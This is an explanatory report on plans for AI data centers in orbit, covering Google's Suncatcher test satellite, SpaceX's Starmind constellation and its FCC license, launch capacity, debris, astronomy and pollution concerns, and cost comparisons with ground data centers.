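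Google's test satellite for its Project Suncatcher research effort launched on 1 October on a SpaceX Falcon 9 rocket. Google built it with the satellite company Planet and equipped it with four of Google's own AI chips, called TPUs. After about three weeks of checks, engineers sent up a request for a haiku as the satellite passed over a ground station. Google's Gemma 4 model wrote one on board, and the satellite sent it down over Svalbard, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Google’s Suncatcher satellite runs Gemma 4 in orbit and writes a haiku*. Beals (2026), in *We’ve received our first response from the Project Suncatcher prototype satellite*, calls it the first AI response from a data center TPU in orbit. Starcloud's Nvidia chip had already been running in orbit for almost a year, so the claim applies only to Google's type of chip.

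The satellite generates at most 1 kW and can run only one of its four chips at a time, for about 20 minutes. Stanciuc attributes the limit to power, whereas Rojas (2026), in *Google tests AI chips in orbit with Project Suncatcher satellite*, gives 15 minutes and attributes it to heat. Both explanations could be right, because a small satellite can be short of both electricity and radiator capacity. Travis Beals, who leads the project, told reporters that the radiators were among the satellite's heaviest parts. Omar Sanseviero of Google DeepMind wrote that the model ran on stored solar energy, so the satellite still needed a battery despite near-constant sunlight.

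Musk is right that both satellites work. They show that a modern AI chip can survive a launch and produce correct output in orbit, but Beals called the Google flight "a very minimal test". AI1 would have to supply 120 times Suncatcher's maximum power and remove the resulting heat, continuously for years.

### Which AI work suits orbit

Running a finished model, which engineers call inference, suits orbit much better than training a new one. A GB300 rack has about 20 terabytes of fast memory, enough to hold a very large model. A satellite with similar hardware could answer a request without exchanging data with its neighbors. Long jobs with small inputs and outputs would also work well, such as a programming task that takes an AI agent an hour. Analyzing pictures from other satellites would work well too, because the pictures are already in space.

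Training the largest models takes tens of thousands of chips that constantly exchange results. On the ground, short cables connect them. In bench tests, Google sent 800 gigabits per second each way between one pair of laser transceivers, but links between satellites would eventually need tens of terabits per second, according to Particle.news' *Google Unveils Project Suncatcher to Build Solar-Powered AI Data Centers in Orbit*. To reach that speed, Google plans to fly its satellites in tight clusters, and it will test the laser links with two satellites in 2027, if its plans hold. Сизов (2026) explains in *Перший супутник для центру обробки даних Google працює онлайн і пише вірші* that SpaceX's satellites will also have lasers but will fly too far apart for this kind of work. SpaceX would therefore probably keep training its biggest models on the ground, even if Starmind works.

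Radiation is a smaller obstacle than one might expect, but a charged particle can still flip a bit in a chip's memory and corrupt data undetected. This might spoil one answer during inference, while during training the error can spread into the model and affect every later step. Google's ground tests suggested that training was more vulnerable than inference.

Radiation also wears chips out over time. Google's chips had no permanent failures at doses of up to 15 kilorads (a unit of absorbed radiation), though their memory began to show irregularities at about 2 kilorads. Google expects a shielded chip to absorb about 0.75 kilorads in five years, which leaves a reasonable margin.

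Repair looks harder to solve. A technician on the ground can swap a broken chip or a leaking hose in an hour, but nobody will visit an AI1. SpaceX has added spare pumping loops and shielding against tiny meteoroids, which protect the cooling system but don't replace dead chips. If 5% of the chips failed each year, 23% would have failed after five years. SpaceX might accept that, since AI chips of that age are usually far behind the newest ones. When Google announced Suncatcher, it listed reliability in orbit among the unsolved problems, along with heat and fast links to the ground, according to Via Satellite's *Google Targets In-Space Computing With ‘Project Suncatcher’ Moonshot* (2025).

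### From one satellite to 200 GW a year

Providing 1 GW of computing would take about 8,300 satellites of 120 kW each. Google's engineers estimated about 10,000, according to 凤凰网. Musk's 200 GW a year would take about 1.7 million satellites every year. The million satellites SpaceX has asked regulators to approve would provide only 120 GW.

The number of launches depends on the satellites' weight. SpaceX says the current Starship can carry about 100 metric tons when the company recovers both stages. That is enough for 47 to 58 AI1 satellites, depending on which of the two weights is right.

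| Computing power | AI1 satellites | Starship launches |
|---|---|---|
| 1 GW | 8,300 | 140 to 180 |
| 1.4 GW, the Colossus sites in August 2026 | 11,700 | 200 to 250 |
| 62.2 GW, SemiAnalysis' forecast of US additions in 2028 | 518,000 | 8,900 to 11,100 |
| 200 GW | 1.7 million | 28,600 to 35,700 |

These comparisons slightly understate the satellites' computing capacity, because a ground site spends part of its power on cooling, while AI1's 120 kW is for computing alone. They also assume that mass, rather than space, limits how many satellites Starship can carry. Starship's last two test flights carried 26 Starlink satellites each. If only 26 AI1 satellites fit on each flight, 1 GW would take 320 launches.

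One gigawatt looks achievable. SpaceX flew about as many launches as that would need in 2025, when it launched its Falcon 9 about 165 times, though the Falcon 9 is a much smaller rocket than Starship. The 200 GW target is much harder because it would require 80 to 100 Starship launches a day, or one about every 15 to 18 minutes, all year. A planned larger Starship with twice the payload would halve the number of launches, and lighter satellites would also reduce it. Bigger satellites would help only if they weighed less per kilowatt.

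SpaceX would also need the chips. Its page lists AI chips as one of three constraints on gigawatt-scale computing in orbit, along with solar power and the mass it can launch, and the company warned in its June filing that it could not secure enough of them. It plans to make its own with Tesla at a factory called Terafab. But 200 GW of chips is about four times the data center capacity that SemiAnalysis expects the world to add in 2027. Moving to orbit would avoid a shortage of electricity or of towns willing to host data centers, but the satellites would compete with ground data centers for the same chips.

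### Starship's flights in September and November

Starmind depends on Starship because AI1 satellites are large and SpaceX needs so many of them. Starship consists of a booster called Super Heavy and the ship itself, which carries the satellites. SpaceX wants to catch both stages with mechanical arms on the launch tower and fly them again soon afterward.

Starship passed two important tests this fall. On 28 September, on its 14th test flight, it reached orbit for the first time and released 26 Starlink V3 satellites, according to Xinhua's *SpaceX completes 15th Starship flight test* (2026). On 13 November, a week after Musk spoke to Baron, the 15th flight released another 26. The ship stayed up for 22 and a half hours and then returned to Texas, where SpaceX caught a ship with the tower's arms for the first time.

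SpaceX had hoped to catch both stages on that flight. Cosmic Log's *Starship soars, but SpaceX misses out on booster catch* (2026) reports that the company called off the booster's catch because of safety concerns and sent the booster toward the Gulf of Mexico. Xinhua reports an ordinary splashdown, but EconoTimes' *Starship Flight 15 Catches Ship as Super Heavy Explodes Before Splashdown* (2026) reports that the booster exploded before it hit the water.

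Losing the booster is less of a setback than it sounds, because SpaceX first caught one in October 2024. The ship was harder to catch because it returns from orbit much faster and needs a heat shield that survives. SpaceX still has to catch both stages on one flight, and then show that a ship can fly again without weeks of repairs. The last two launches were 46 days apart. *Data centers dans l'espace* (Rahmoune, 2026) reports Google's estimate that Starship must fly 1,800 times before data centers in space become viable.

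### Musk's schedule and his earlier dates

Musk expects the Starmind launches to start slowly, around the third quarter of 2027. He told Baron that they would probably reach "significant volume" in 2028 and "very, very large volume" in 2029. According to SpaceX's page, a factory in Bastrop, Texas, will produce AI satellites in the thousands "as soon as late 2027", so the first launches would presumably carry a small early batch. 凤凰网 reports that Musk also predicted that by late 2028 or 2029, computing in orbit could match or overtake what companies are adding on the ground.

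His earlier dates for SpaceX have a mixed record.

| Goal | Musk's date | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| First flight of the Falcon Heavy rocket | 2013 (said in 2011) | February 2018 |
| Starlink internet service | About 2020 (said in 2015) | Public testing began in October 2020 |
| Cargo flights to Mars | 2022 (said in 2017) | None so far |
| Starship in orbit | Within six months (said in September 2019) | September 2026 |

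Starlink, the closest precedent for Starmind, was roughly on time, but SpaceX launched its satellites on the Falcon 9, which had been flying for years. Starmind needs a new rocket, and the long delays were all for new rockets.

Musk's date for the first launch is believable. Starship has delivered satellites to orbit twice, Nvidia has shown its hardware, and launching a few AI1 satellites would be enough to meet that date. His dates for large volumes are much harder to believe. If Starship flew every week in 2028 and carried only AI1 satellites, SpaceX would add about 0.3 GW of computing that year, less than a quarter of what the Colossus sites in Memphis and Southaven already draw.

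## Who must approve data centers in orbit, and who objects

When Musk wrote his post on election night, SpaceX did not yet have permission to launch Starmind. Three weeks later, on 25 November, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US agency that regulates radio and satellites, authorized up to a million of the company's computing satellites. That authorization didn't require the consent of any county board, but SpaceX also needs several other approvals, some of which involve neighbors.

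### The permissions SpaceX needs

An American company needs an FCC license to put a radio transmitter on a satellite, and the agency also uses its licensing power to enforce rules on space debris. The FCC ruled on Starmind's million orbiting computers because they carry backup radio antennas. Lasers would carry Starmind's data, and SpaceX told the FCC that normally none of the satellites would be transmitting by radio.

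The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) licenses rocket launches and reviews their environmental effects around each launch site. It has approved Starship launches from pad 39A at Kennedy Space Center in Florida, according to KeepTrack's *FAA Approves Starship Launches from LC-39A, FCC Accepts Orbital Data Center Filing*. *Starmind: licensed, not proven* (Canales, 2026), an analysis for the newsletter Satellite Insights, puts the Starship launches that agencies have approved or cleared at about 145 a year: up to 25 from Starbase in South Texas, 44 from pad 39A, and 76 from a pad at neighboring Cape Canaveral. If every flight carried a full load of AI1 satellites, SpaceX would add 0.8 to 1 GW of computing a year.

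Radio frequencies also need international coordination. The FCC sends SpaceX's plans to the International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency that keeps the world register of frequencies, and operators in different countries then work out how to avoid interfering with each other. The union can't forbid a launch. Under the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, each country must authorize and supervise its own companies in space, and other countries get no veto. *FCC clears SpaceX Starmind data centre satellites to fly* (Boucher, 2026) reports that the first Starmind satellites would fly just below Canadian ones. Canada can raise concerns about that but can't block the satellites.

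Local and state officials still have power over buildings on the ground. SpaceX's satellite factory in Bastrop, its planned chip factory and any new ground stations need the usual land, air and water permits. Residents have less leverage over these projects than over data centers on the ground, because Texas counties have almost no zoning power, one factory can supply the whole constellation, and SpaceX already has Starlink ground stations around the world.

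### What the FCC granted

SpaceX applied on 30 January 2026. The FCC (2026) accepted the application five days later and gave the public until 6 March to comment or petition against it. SpaceX then had ten days to answer, and its opponents had another week to reply. The process took a little under ten months, according to TechSpot's *FCC gives SpaceX the go-ahead to build a million-satellite data center network* (2026). The FCC took longer to review a single satellite for Reflect Orbital, a company that wants to reflect sunlight onto Earth at night. Reflect Orbital applied in July 2025 and waited more than eleven months for the FCC's *Order and Authorization* (2026).

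The FCC's Space Bureau, a staff office, issued the 14-page order on Starmind under authority that the agency's commissioners have delegated to it. The commissioners did not vote on Starmind. Chairman Brendan Carr, a Trump appointee, said the decision "opens a bold new frontier".

The bureau approved only part of SpaceX's million-satellite plan. SpaceX had asked for altitudes from 500 to 2,000 km and got 500 to 1,002 km, according to EconoTimes' *FCC Conditionally Approves SpaceX Plan* (2026). The bureau also accepted the company's debris plan only below 600 km, Canales reports, although SpaceX's layout puts nearly all the satellites above that. SpaceX will therefore probably need another decision before it can launch most of them.

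The order requires SpaceX to have one satellite working by November 2033, 100,000 by November 2035, 500,000 by November 2038 and the full million by November 2040, according to CircleID's *FCC Authorizes SpaceX’s Million-Satellite Orbital Data Center Constellation*. This schedule matches the telecommunication union's rule for large constellations, which allows seven years for the first satellite and requires 10%, 50% and 100% of the constellation two, five and seven years after that.

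These terms are generous at first. SpaceX has seven years to launch one Starmind satellite. By contrast, when the FCC authorized 7,500 more Starlink satellites in January, it required the company to launch half of them by December 2028, according to Advanced Television's *FCC approves extra 7,500 Starlink satellites* (2026). SpaceX also didn't have to post a bond for Starmind. An operator forfeits this money if it fails to build, which discourages companies from reserving rights they may never use.

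The later deadlines look close to impossible to meet. Going from 500,000 satellites to a million in two years would take 4,300 to 5,300 Starship launches a year, at least 29 times as many as agencies have cleared. Canales expects a demonstration and "perhaps a pilot fleet". He used to work for the satellite company Viasat, which opposed the application, but the launch numbers are consistent with his forecast. Under the FCC's usual practice, an operator that misses a deadline keeps the satellites it has launched but loses the right to add the rest, so SpaceX risks little by asking for a million.

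The authorization is still a large change for the FCC. In January the agency capped SpaceX's second-generation Starlink satellites at 15,000 and deferred a decision on 14,988 others, including those above 600 km. Ten months later it authorized 67 times as many satellites, of a design that has never flown. It has also been rewriting its rules to speed up approvals. An FCC summary describes replacing the traditional process with a "licensing assembly line" and setting clear criteria for when an application serves the public interest.

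### Debris and the night sky

The European Space Agency counted 16,910 satellites in orbit early in 2026, according to Broadband Breakfast's *SpaceX Seeks FCC Approval For One Million Satellites in Space* (2026). A million more would multiply that number by 60. Adam Becker, an astrophysicist and author, warned of "a cascading set of space junk collisions" in an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, *FCC says SpaceX can deploy 1 million satellites* (2026). Satellites in low orbit travel at about 7.5 km a second, so one crash can produce thousands of fragments, each able to destroy another satellite.

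Working satellites can steer out of the way, so the main danger comes from those that fail. If 1% of Starmind's satellites failed in orbit, they would leave 10,000 objects of about two tons each that nobody could steer. Traces of air below 600 km usually pull a dead satellite down within years or a couple of decades, but at 1,000 km it can stay up for centuries. AI1 would come down sooner than a compact satellite because its large panels would catch more air, but the FCC still had good reason to stop at 600 km.

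In its application, SpaceX responded to the worry about crowding by promising to use "largely unused orbital altitudes", Scientific American reported. That is only partly reassuring, because old debris is densest at around 800 to 900 km, within the range SpaceX requested. The company's better argument is that it already steers more than 10,000 Starlink satellites around other objects. The FCC found the plan consistent with its debris rules.

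The American Astronomical Society, which represents professional astronomers, petitioned the FCC to deny the application. Brogan (2026) reported in *FCC approves 1 million data centers in space* that the society said afterward it was "disheartened and dismayed", and that other astronomical organizations were also alarmed. A week later, Keith (2026) reported in *Astronomers Warn SpaceX's Orbital Data Centers Could Threaten Night Sky* that astronomers had warned the constellation could disrupt research.

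The society argues that Starmind's satellites would be larger, brighter, more numerous and visible for longer. The geometry supports the last point. A satellite directly overhead at 500 km stays in sunlight until the sun is 22 degrees below the horizon. At 1,000 km it stays lit until the sun is 30 degrees below, which at middle latitudes is roughly 40 minutes later. Astronomers treat the sky as fully dark once the sun is 18 degrees below the horizon, so the satellites would shine during good observing time at the start and end of the night. They would leave streaks across long exposures, and software can't recover what lies behind a bright streak.

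SpaceX has dimmed its Starlink satellites with mirror-like films and by changing how they face the sun. Dimming AI1 would be harder, because it has to keep about 600 square meters of solar panel pointed at the sun. Observatories could probably plan around the nuisance of a few hundred satellites, but hundreds of thousands would be much harder to plan around. The FCC's order doesn't require SpaceX to build a small fleet first and measure the effect.

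### Pollution of the upper atmosphere

Satellites in low orbit normally burn up when they are retired. If AI1 satellites lasted five years, as Starlink satellites are meant to, SpaceX would have to replace 200,000 a year to keep a million in orbit. About 550 would burn up every day, adding 340,000 to 420,000 tons of material a year to the upper atmosphere. Meteoroids add perhaps 15,000 tons a year, though estimates vary widely.

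Much of a satellite is aluminum, which forms oxide particles as it burns. Scientists worry that these could damage the ozone layer or change how the upper atmosphere absorbs heat. There is still little evidence of harm, but the metal is certainly reaching the stratosphere. American researchers sampled the stratosphere from aircraft when a few thousand satellites were in orbit, and reported in 2023 that about 10% of the larger sulfuric acid particles contained metals from burned-up spacecraft.

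Rocket exhaust is the other source. A Starship launch emits around 3,000 tons of carbon dioxide, so keeping a million satellites in orbit would produce 10 to 13 million tons a year. Gas plants powering the same 120 GW of computing on the ground would emit about 400 million. Neither figure includes making the hardware. Rockets also put soot and water vapor directly into the stratosphere, where soot lasts for years instead of days, and nobody has experience with thousands of Starship launches a year.

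SpaceX called environmental concerns "baseless fearmongering" in its *Consolidated Opposition to Petitions and Response to Comments* (2026), and the Center for Space Environmentalism (2026) quoted the phrase in its reply a week later. SpaceX has also asked to leave some dead satellites in high orbits, or send them into orbit around the sun, instead of burning them up. This would reduce the pollution, but satellites left in high orbits around Earth would add to the debris problem. The FCC deferred the request.

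The FCC dismissed environmental concerns as outside its authority, the Associated Press reported. Common Dreams' *Environmental Advocates, Astronomers Denounce FCC Approval* (2026) describes the anger that the approval came without an environmental review. The FAA reviews environmental effects, but only around particular launch sites. No US agency has therefore had to study how a million satellites would affect the atmosphere, which is the critics' best argument.

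Opponents can ask the full commission to review the bureau's decision within 30 days and can then go to court. They are unlikely to succeed, because the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the FCC's Starlink approvals in 2022 and 2024, both times against opponents who wanted an environmental review. The judges may be more hesitant to uphold an approval for a million satellites.

### The rival operators

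Amazon, through its subsidiary Kuiper Systems, and Viasat also petitioned against Starmind. Objections in the case included radio interference, crowded orbits and debris. Both companies sell or plan to sell satellite internet in competition with Starlink, so they would benefit if SpaceX were slowed down. But they also have an interest in Starmind's safety, because their satellites would have to fly near its satellites or pass through their altitudes on the way up.

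SpaceX had a good answer to the objection about interference. It had asked to use its backup frequencies without protection from other operators' signals and without interfering with them, so it argued that it couldn't shut those operators out of the band. The FCC wrote these terms into the license. If SpaceX causes harmful interference, it must stop transmitting until it has fixed the problem. The bureau denied all three petitions.

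### Starship's neighbors

Rocket launches expose nearby residents to much louder noise than a data center does. Starship's first flight, in April 2023, blew apart the concrete under its pad in South Texas and dropped sandy grit on Port Isabel, a town about six miles away. SpaceX later installed a water-cooled steel plate, which has largely solved that problem. The launches are still loud, and the authorities still close the road to Boca Chica, the public beach beside the pad, for launches and some tests.

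Eleven days after that first flight, conservation groups and the Carrizo/Comecrudo Nation of Texas sued the FAA. They argued that it should have prepared a full environmental impact statement, the most thorough kind of federal review, before approving launches next to a wildlife refuge. A federal judge ruled for the FAA in September 2025. By then the agency had raised the site's limit from 5 Starship launches a year to 25, and SpaceX had kept launching throughout the case.

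Residents of Starbase, the SpaceX launch site, voted 212 to 6 to become a city in May 2025. Most of the voters worked for SpaceX or had some connection to it. People in Port Isabel and Brownsville hear the launches but can't vote out the Starbase government, because they live outside the city. Some of them welcome the company and the work it brings.

### Two ways to get permission

| | Data center on the ground | Data center in orbit |
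|---|---|---|
| Who has a say | Residents at hearings, and sometimes all local voters | Anyone who files comments with the FCC, and people near launch sites during FAA reviews |
| Who can refuse | Cities, counties, state agencies, and sometimes voters | The FCC and the FAA |
| Who bears the harm | People near the site and customers of the local utility | People near launch sites, astronomers, other satellite operators, and possibly everyone through the atmosphere |
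| How long approval takes | Weeks to years for each site | Under ten months for the FCC license, and about 20 months for the review of pad 39A |

Approval for orbit isn't always faster than approval on the ground. Cochise County scheduled a hearing on SpaceX's Arizona campus for less than a month after the company announced it. Orbit's larger advantage is that one approval can cover much more computing. The FCC's license covers 120 GW on paper. To build that much on the ground, a developer would have to persuade 20 counties to each accept a campus as big as the one in Arizona, and any of them could refuse.

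The strongest case that orbit avoids local refusal is that satellites are outside a city's control and away from its residents. Szondy (2026), in *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation*, describes orbital data centers as a way to sidestep the regulatory limits on the ground, which is mostly fair. Trenton can cap data centers at 25 MW inside the city, but it has no power over a satellite overhead. Orbit would also address some of the objections themselves. A satellite would not cause the noise, water use or higher electricity bills that a family in Monterey Park worried about. If SpaceX can launch from a few existing sites, far fewer people will live beside the disruption.

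The case against leaving approval to the FCC is that the public has too little say in the decision. The FCC did ask for comments, and the Secure World Foundation, which works to keep space usable, praised its "consultative approach" in *Comments on SpaceX's Orbital Data Center Application*. But commenting gives people much less power than voting. In Monterey Park, 10,321 people could ban data centers from their city. If the same number had written to the FCC about pollution, it would have told them, as it told everyone else, that the subject was outside its authority. People in other countries will live under the same satellites, and they can't vote for the president who appoints the FCC's chairman.

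Both arguments are sound, but for fleets of different sizes. With a few thousand satellites, SpaceX could avoid a lot of local opposition and do fairly little harm. A million satellites would bring local opposition back, near launch sites. At 4,300 launches a year, a Starship would take off about 12 times a day, and both of its stages would usually cause a sonic boom on return. SpaceX can't launch nearly that many from the three cleared sites under their present limits. It would have to ask the FAA to allow more launches or find new sites, which would also have people living nearby.

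## Whether orbit is a cheaper or faster answer to local opposition

On 31 October 2026, three days before the election, Musk forecast on X that new AI capacity in orbit would overtake new capacity on the ground around the end of 2028 and be far ahead in 2029, according to IT之家's *全球首富马斯克预言：2029 年太空 AI 算力将远超地面算力* (2026), a Chinese report from the same day.

That week Amanda Peterson Corio, Google's global head of data center energy, told a conference in California that a data center in orbit could cost up to 100 times as much as one on the ground. "Let's explore all the terrestrial options before we go extraterrestrial," she said, according to The Information's *Google Energy Chief*.

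### What the two figures compare

Musk was comparing how much capacity companies add each month in orbit and on the ground, not costs or the total amount of computing. Most computing would stay on the ground for some time after orbit began adding more each month.

Corio was comparing the cost of orbit with the cost of the ground, and a factor of 100 was her upper limit. TechRadar's *Just a moonshot?* reports that the short seller Jim Chanos took her to mean $5 trillion per gigawatt. That is far above SemiAnalysis's estimate for 2026, which puts orbit at a little over four times the cost of the ground. A factor of 100 is easier to believe for a small prototype like Google's, which can run only one of its four chips at a time.

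Google has interests on both sides. Its parent company, Alphabet, owned 6.11% of SpaceX at the end of 2025, and Corio's job is to find power on the ground. Travis Beals, who leads Google's satellite project, is more hopeful about orbit, but he too said in October that he didn't expect it to become cheaper within five years.

To fulfill Musk's forecast, SpaceX would have to launch far more often than it ever has. SemiAnalysis expects the United States alone to add 62.2 GW on the ground in 2028, or about 5.2 GW a month. Matching that with AI1 satellites would take 24 to 30 Starship launches a day. In February, Musk said that the AI capacity he wanted in orbit would need about 10,000 launches a year, or about 27 a day, according to Fortune (2026). SpaceX's record is 165 launches in a year, set in 2025.

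The forecast is more plausible if Musk meant only SpaceX's own additions. He made it after Shaun Maguire, a partner at the investment firm Sequoia, predicted that SpaceX's revenue would grow from $51.5 billion in 2026 to $731 billion in 2028, according to 界面's *马斯克：预计2028年底太空AI算力新增规模将超过地面* (2026). The bank JPMorgan expects SpaceX to have about 9 GW on the ground by 2029, which means adding roughly 0.2 GW a month. Adding that much in orbit would still take about one Starship launch a day, more than twice the rate US agencies have cleared.

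In August, Musk posted that orbit would be "the only way to scale AI probably sometime in 2029" and blamed "power availability & permitting problems on land", according to Benzinga's *Elon Musk Says AI Could Hit Earth's Power Wall in 2029* (2026). Permitting problems include refusals by towns, so Musk came closer to citing local opposition here than in his February memo about hardship. But the phrase also covers state air permits and environmental reviews.

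Corio agrees with him about permits. According to TechRadar, she thinks the country has enough electricity, and that permits and grid connection studies are the main obstacles. She proposes fixing those problems on the ground.

### The cost of a kilowatt in each place

*To Boldly Go* (Nishball, Myana and Holbrook, 2026), a SemiAnalysis study, priced the same 30.5 kW cluster of 16 Nvidia B300 chips on the ground and in orbit. Dividing its 2026 figures by 30.5 gives the cost per kilowatt (amounts are rounded).

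| | On the ground | In orbit |
|---|---|---|
| Chips and servers | $32,300 | $32,200 |
| Building, power equipment and cooling | $12,500 | none |
| Satellite, with solar panels and radiators | none | $49,200 |
| Launch | none | $52,500 |
| Total to build | $44,900 | $133,900 |
| Useful life, excluding chips on the ground | 15 years | 5 years |
| Electricity and operations, per year | $950 | $1,650 |
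| Full cost per year, with financing and spares | $11,400 | $50,100 |

A data center in orbit costs about three times as much to build as one on the ground, but more than four times as much per year, mainly because the satellite lasts only a third as long as a building. Investors would also want a higher return on an unproven technology, so the study assumes financing costs of 15% a year in orbit and 10.3% on the ground. Nobody can repair the satellites, so the operator launches 20% more chips than it needs, compared with up to 5% in spares on the ground. Radiation faults also reduce computing time by 5%.

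Free sunlight saves little money. At the study's electricity price of 8.7 cents per kilowatt-hour, running and cooling a kilowatt of chips for a year on the ground costs about $820, and the chips cost 39 times as much.

SpaceX's AI1 should cost less to launch per kilowatt than the satellite in this study. The study puts Falcon 9 launches at $1,400 to $1,800 per kilogram, which implies that its satellite provides about 30 kW per ton. SpaceX gives a figure of 70 kW per ton for AI1. At the same launch price, launching AI1 would cost $20,000 to $26,000 per kilowatt, about half the amount in the table.

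Ground costs are also uncertain. *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* (van Berkel, 2026) puts a 1 GW ground data center at $35 billion to $60 billion to build and about $0.9 billion a year to run. The building cost includes $14 billion to $18 billion for electrical equipment, $5 billion to $10 billion for cooling, and $7 billion to $12 billion for land and construction. Orbit replaces these three costs, which total at least twice the $12.5 billion per gigawatt in the SemiAnalysis study. If van Berkel's estimates are right, moving to orbit could save more than the SemiAnalysis figure implies.

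### How far launch prices must fall

Google's engineers set a target launch price of $200 per kilogram. In *Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design*, Agüera y Arcas, Beals and colleagues (2025) calculated that at this price, launching a satellite like the second-generation Starlink would cost about $810 per kilowatt for each year of its life. American data centers pay $570 to $3,000 per kilowatt a year for power, so launch would cost about as much as the electricity it saves. The comparison leaves out the cost of building the satellite, and the engineers say it isn't a full economic analysis.

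In one projection, the launch price reaches $200 per kilogram by about 2035 if it keeps falling by 20% each time the total mass launched doubles. That would take around 180 Starship launches a year.

Forethought's *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* (2026) gives a more complete comparison of the cost of 1 GW over five years. Each total includes $25.6 billion for chips and servers. A grid-connected data center on the ground costs $37.6 billion. One in orbit costs $48.2 billion at a launch price of $250 per kilogram, $35.0 billion at $100 and $30.3 billion at $50. The two cheaper orbital cases also assume lighter hardware. Forethought allows for 9% of the computing failing each year, which adds 38% to the cost of everything except the chips.

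Turyshev (2026), in *Orbital Data Centers*, an analysis from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, works out how much an operator can afford to pay per kilogram. Orbit can compete when

(L + B) × m + communications + operations ≤ C

Turyshev estimates that a ground data center spends $10,000 to $40,000 per kilowatt on its building, power equipment and cooling. If a satellite needs 40 kilograms per kilowatt, building and launching it must cost no more than $250 to $1,000 per kilogram to match that. SpaceX's public price for a Falcon 9 launch alone is about $3,400 per kilogram.

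If SpaceX's figure holds in practice, AI1 would need only about 14 kilograms per kilowatt, and the limit would rise to between $700 and $2,800 per kilogram. At a launch price of $250 per kilogram, launching 1 GW of AI1 satellites would cost $3.6 billion, much less than the chips. The main uncertainty would then be the cost of building the satellites.

Musk has claimed that Starship will make reaching orbit a hundred times cheaper, which would lower Forethought's current figure of $1,500 per kilogram to $15. Forethought estimates Starship's costs based on how many times SpaceX can fly each rocket, assuming a payload of 150 tons.

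| Flights per booster and ship | Cost per kilogram | Reduction from $1,500 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | $93 | 16 times |
| 25 | $51 | 29 times |
| 50 | $32 | 47 times |
| 100 | $19 | 79 times |

Fuel and ground operations come to about $13 per kilogram, so a hundredfold reduction is possible but leaves almost nothing to cover the cost of the rocket itself. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues also estimate a cost of $15 or less per kilogram if SpaceX reuses the parts 100 times. SpaceX's most-flown Falcon booster had flown about 33 times by May, and no Starship upper stage has flown twice. The current Starship carries about 100 tons, which raises every cost in the table by half.

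In Forethought's model, orbital data centers become competitive when launch prices fall fifteenfold, to about $100 per kilogram, so they don't need a hundredfold reduction. A further drop from $100 to $15 would save about $1,200 per kilowatt of AI1, or 4% of what the chips cost.

The forecasts disagree more about dates. Van Berkel quotes Musk estimating in October 2025 that orbit would be the cheapest place for AI within two to three years. In May, Forethought expected orbit to become competitive in three to five years if Starship stayed on track. Nishball and colleagues expect costs to be equal around 2040, though they think orbit could be only 30% more expensive by the early 2030s. That is close to Forethought's result at $250 per kilogram, where orbit costs 28% more than a grid-connected site.

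### The doubts of Altman, Son and Bezos

Earlier in 2026, OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman called orbital data centers "ridiculous" under current conditions, according to TechRadar. Conditions have improved since then because Starship has reached orbit. But Altman is still right about present costs if the SemiAnalysis estimate is anywhere near correct.

Masayoshi Son, the founder of the investment company SoftBank, sees little point in orbital data centers. By early November he had argued that electricity is a small part of a data center's operating costs, and that saving on it wouldn't cover transport, maintenance and communication delays, according to 凤凰网's *马斯克再抛狂言：AI算力将100%搬上太空* (2026). Van Berkel puts energy at about two-thirds of operating costs, so Son is wrong about those. His argument does hold for the total cost, because five years of energy for 1 GW costs about $3 billion, compared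 with $35 billion to $60 billion to build the site.

Both men have large investments in ground data centers. Jeff Bezos has more reason to favor orbit because he owns the rocket company Blue Origin, but he expected orbital data centers to take up to 20 years to become cheaper than those on the ground, according to The Decoder's *SpaceX wants to put data centers in orbit*, published shortly before SpaceX's stock market listing in June.

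Bezos is already entering the market rather than waiting 20 years. Blue Origin has applied to launch up to 51,600 data center satellites. Slashdot's *Google Signs Deal With Blue Origin to Send Satellite Data Centers* (2026) reports that the company also agreed in November to launch satellites for Google, each with about the capacity of one data center rack. The deal doesn't mean that Bezos or Google has changed forecasts, because a company can reasonably pay for early tests of something it expects to be uneconomical for years.

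### When opposition would tip the balance

Local opposition makes orbit the cheaper choice only if

extra cost of orbit < cost of delay + cost of concessions + expected cost of refusal

The expected cost of refusal is the chance that officials or voters turn the project down, multiplied by what the developer would then lose. Because the developer can still build elsewhere, that loss is mainly planning costs and the time needed to start again, not the value of the whole campus.

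Nishball and colleagues estimate that getting 200 MW running six months early is worth $400 million to $500 million. At that rate, if opponents delay a 1 GW campus by a year but don't stop it, the delay would cost $4 billion to $5 billion. A developer whose chips sit idle could lose closer to the full year's revenue, which is $12 billion to $13 billion per gigawatt in the same study.

The highest figure comes from SpaceX's business. Anthropic pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for roughly 300 MW, according to R&D World. That works out to $50 billion a year per gigawatt, the top of Musk's range.

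SpaceX's current projects give a rough price for concessions. The $3.6 billion of grid upgrades for its 6 GW Arizona campus comes to $0.6 billion per gigawatt. The $220 million it offered Brownsville, beside a 750 MW power plant, comes to about $0.3 billion per gigawatt. Adding the two rates gives about $0.9 billion per gigawatt.

The last column below shows the launch price at which orbit and a grid-connected campus would cost the same. It comes from drawing a straight line through Forethought's results at $250 and $100 per kilogram, so it is only a rough guide.

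| Value of the year's delay | Delay plus concessions | Break-even launch price |
|---|---|---|
| No delay or concessions | $0 | $130 per kg |
| Value of having the capacity early | $5–6 billion | $190 per kg |
| A year's revenue at ordinary prices | $13–14 billion | $280 per kg |
| A year's revenue at Anthropic's price | $51 billion | $710 per kg |

At today's launch prices, orbit is the more expensive choice in every row of the table. In the SemiAnalysis estimate for 2026, it would cost about $193 billion more than the ground over five years, which is nearly four times the highest cost of delay. If launch prices fell below about $130 per kilogram, orbit would be cheaper even without local opposition. Local opposition can therefore make orbit the cheaper choice only at launch prices between that level and today's, most likely from $130 to $280 per kilogram.

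The bottom row probably overstates the cost of delay, because much of the revenue would arrive a year late instead of disappearing, and a developer may be able to use its chips elsewhere. Nishball and colleagues argue that chips, not buildings or power, will be the main shortage for the next few years, with tens of gigawatts of data center space to spare. If so, a company that loses one site should be able to rent another.

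The comparison also holds only if data centers in orbit can do the same work as those on the ground. A campus built to train large models has no real substitute in orbit, because the links between satellites are too slow for that training.

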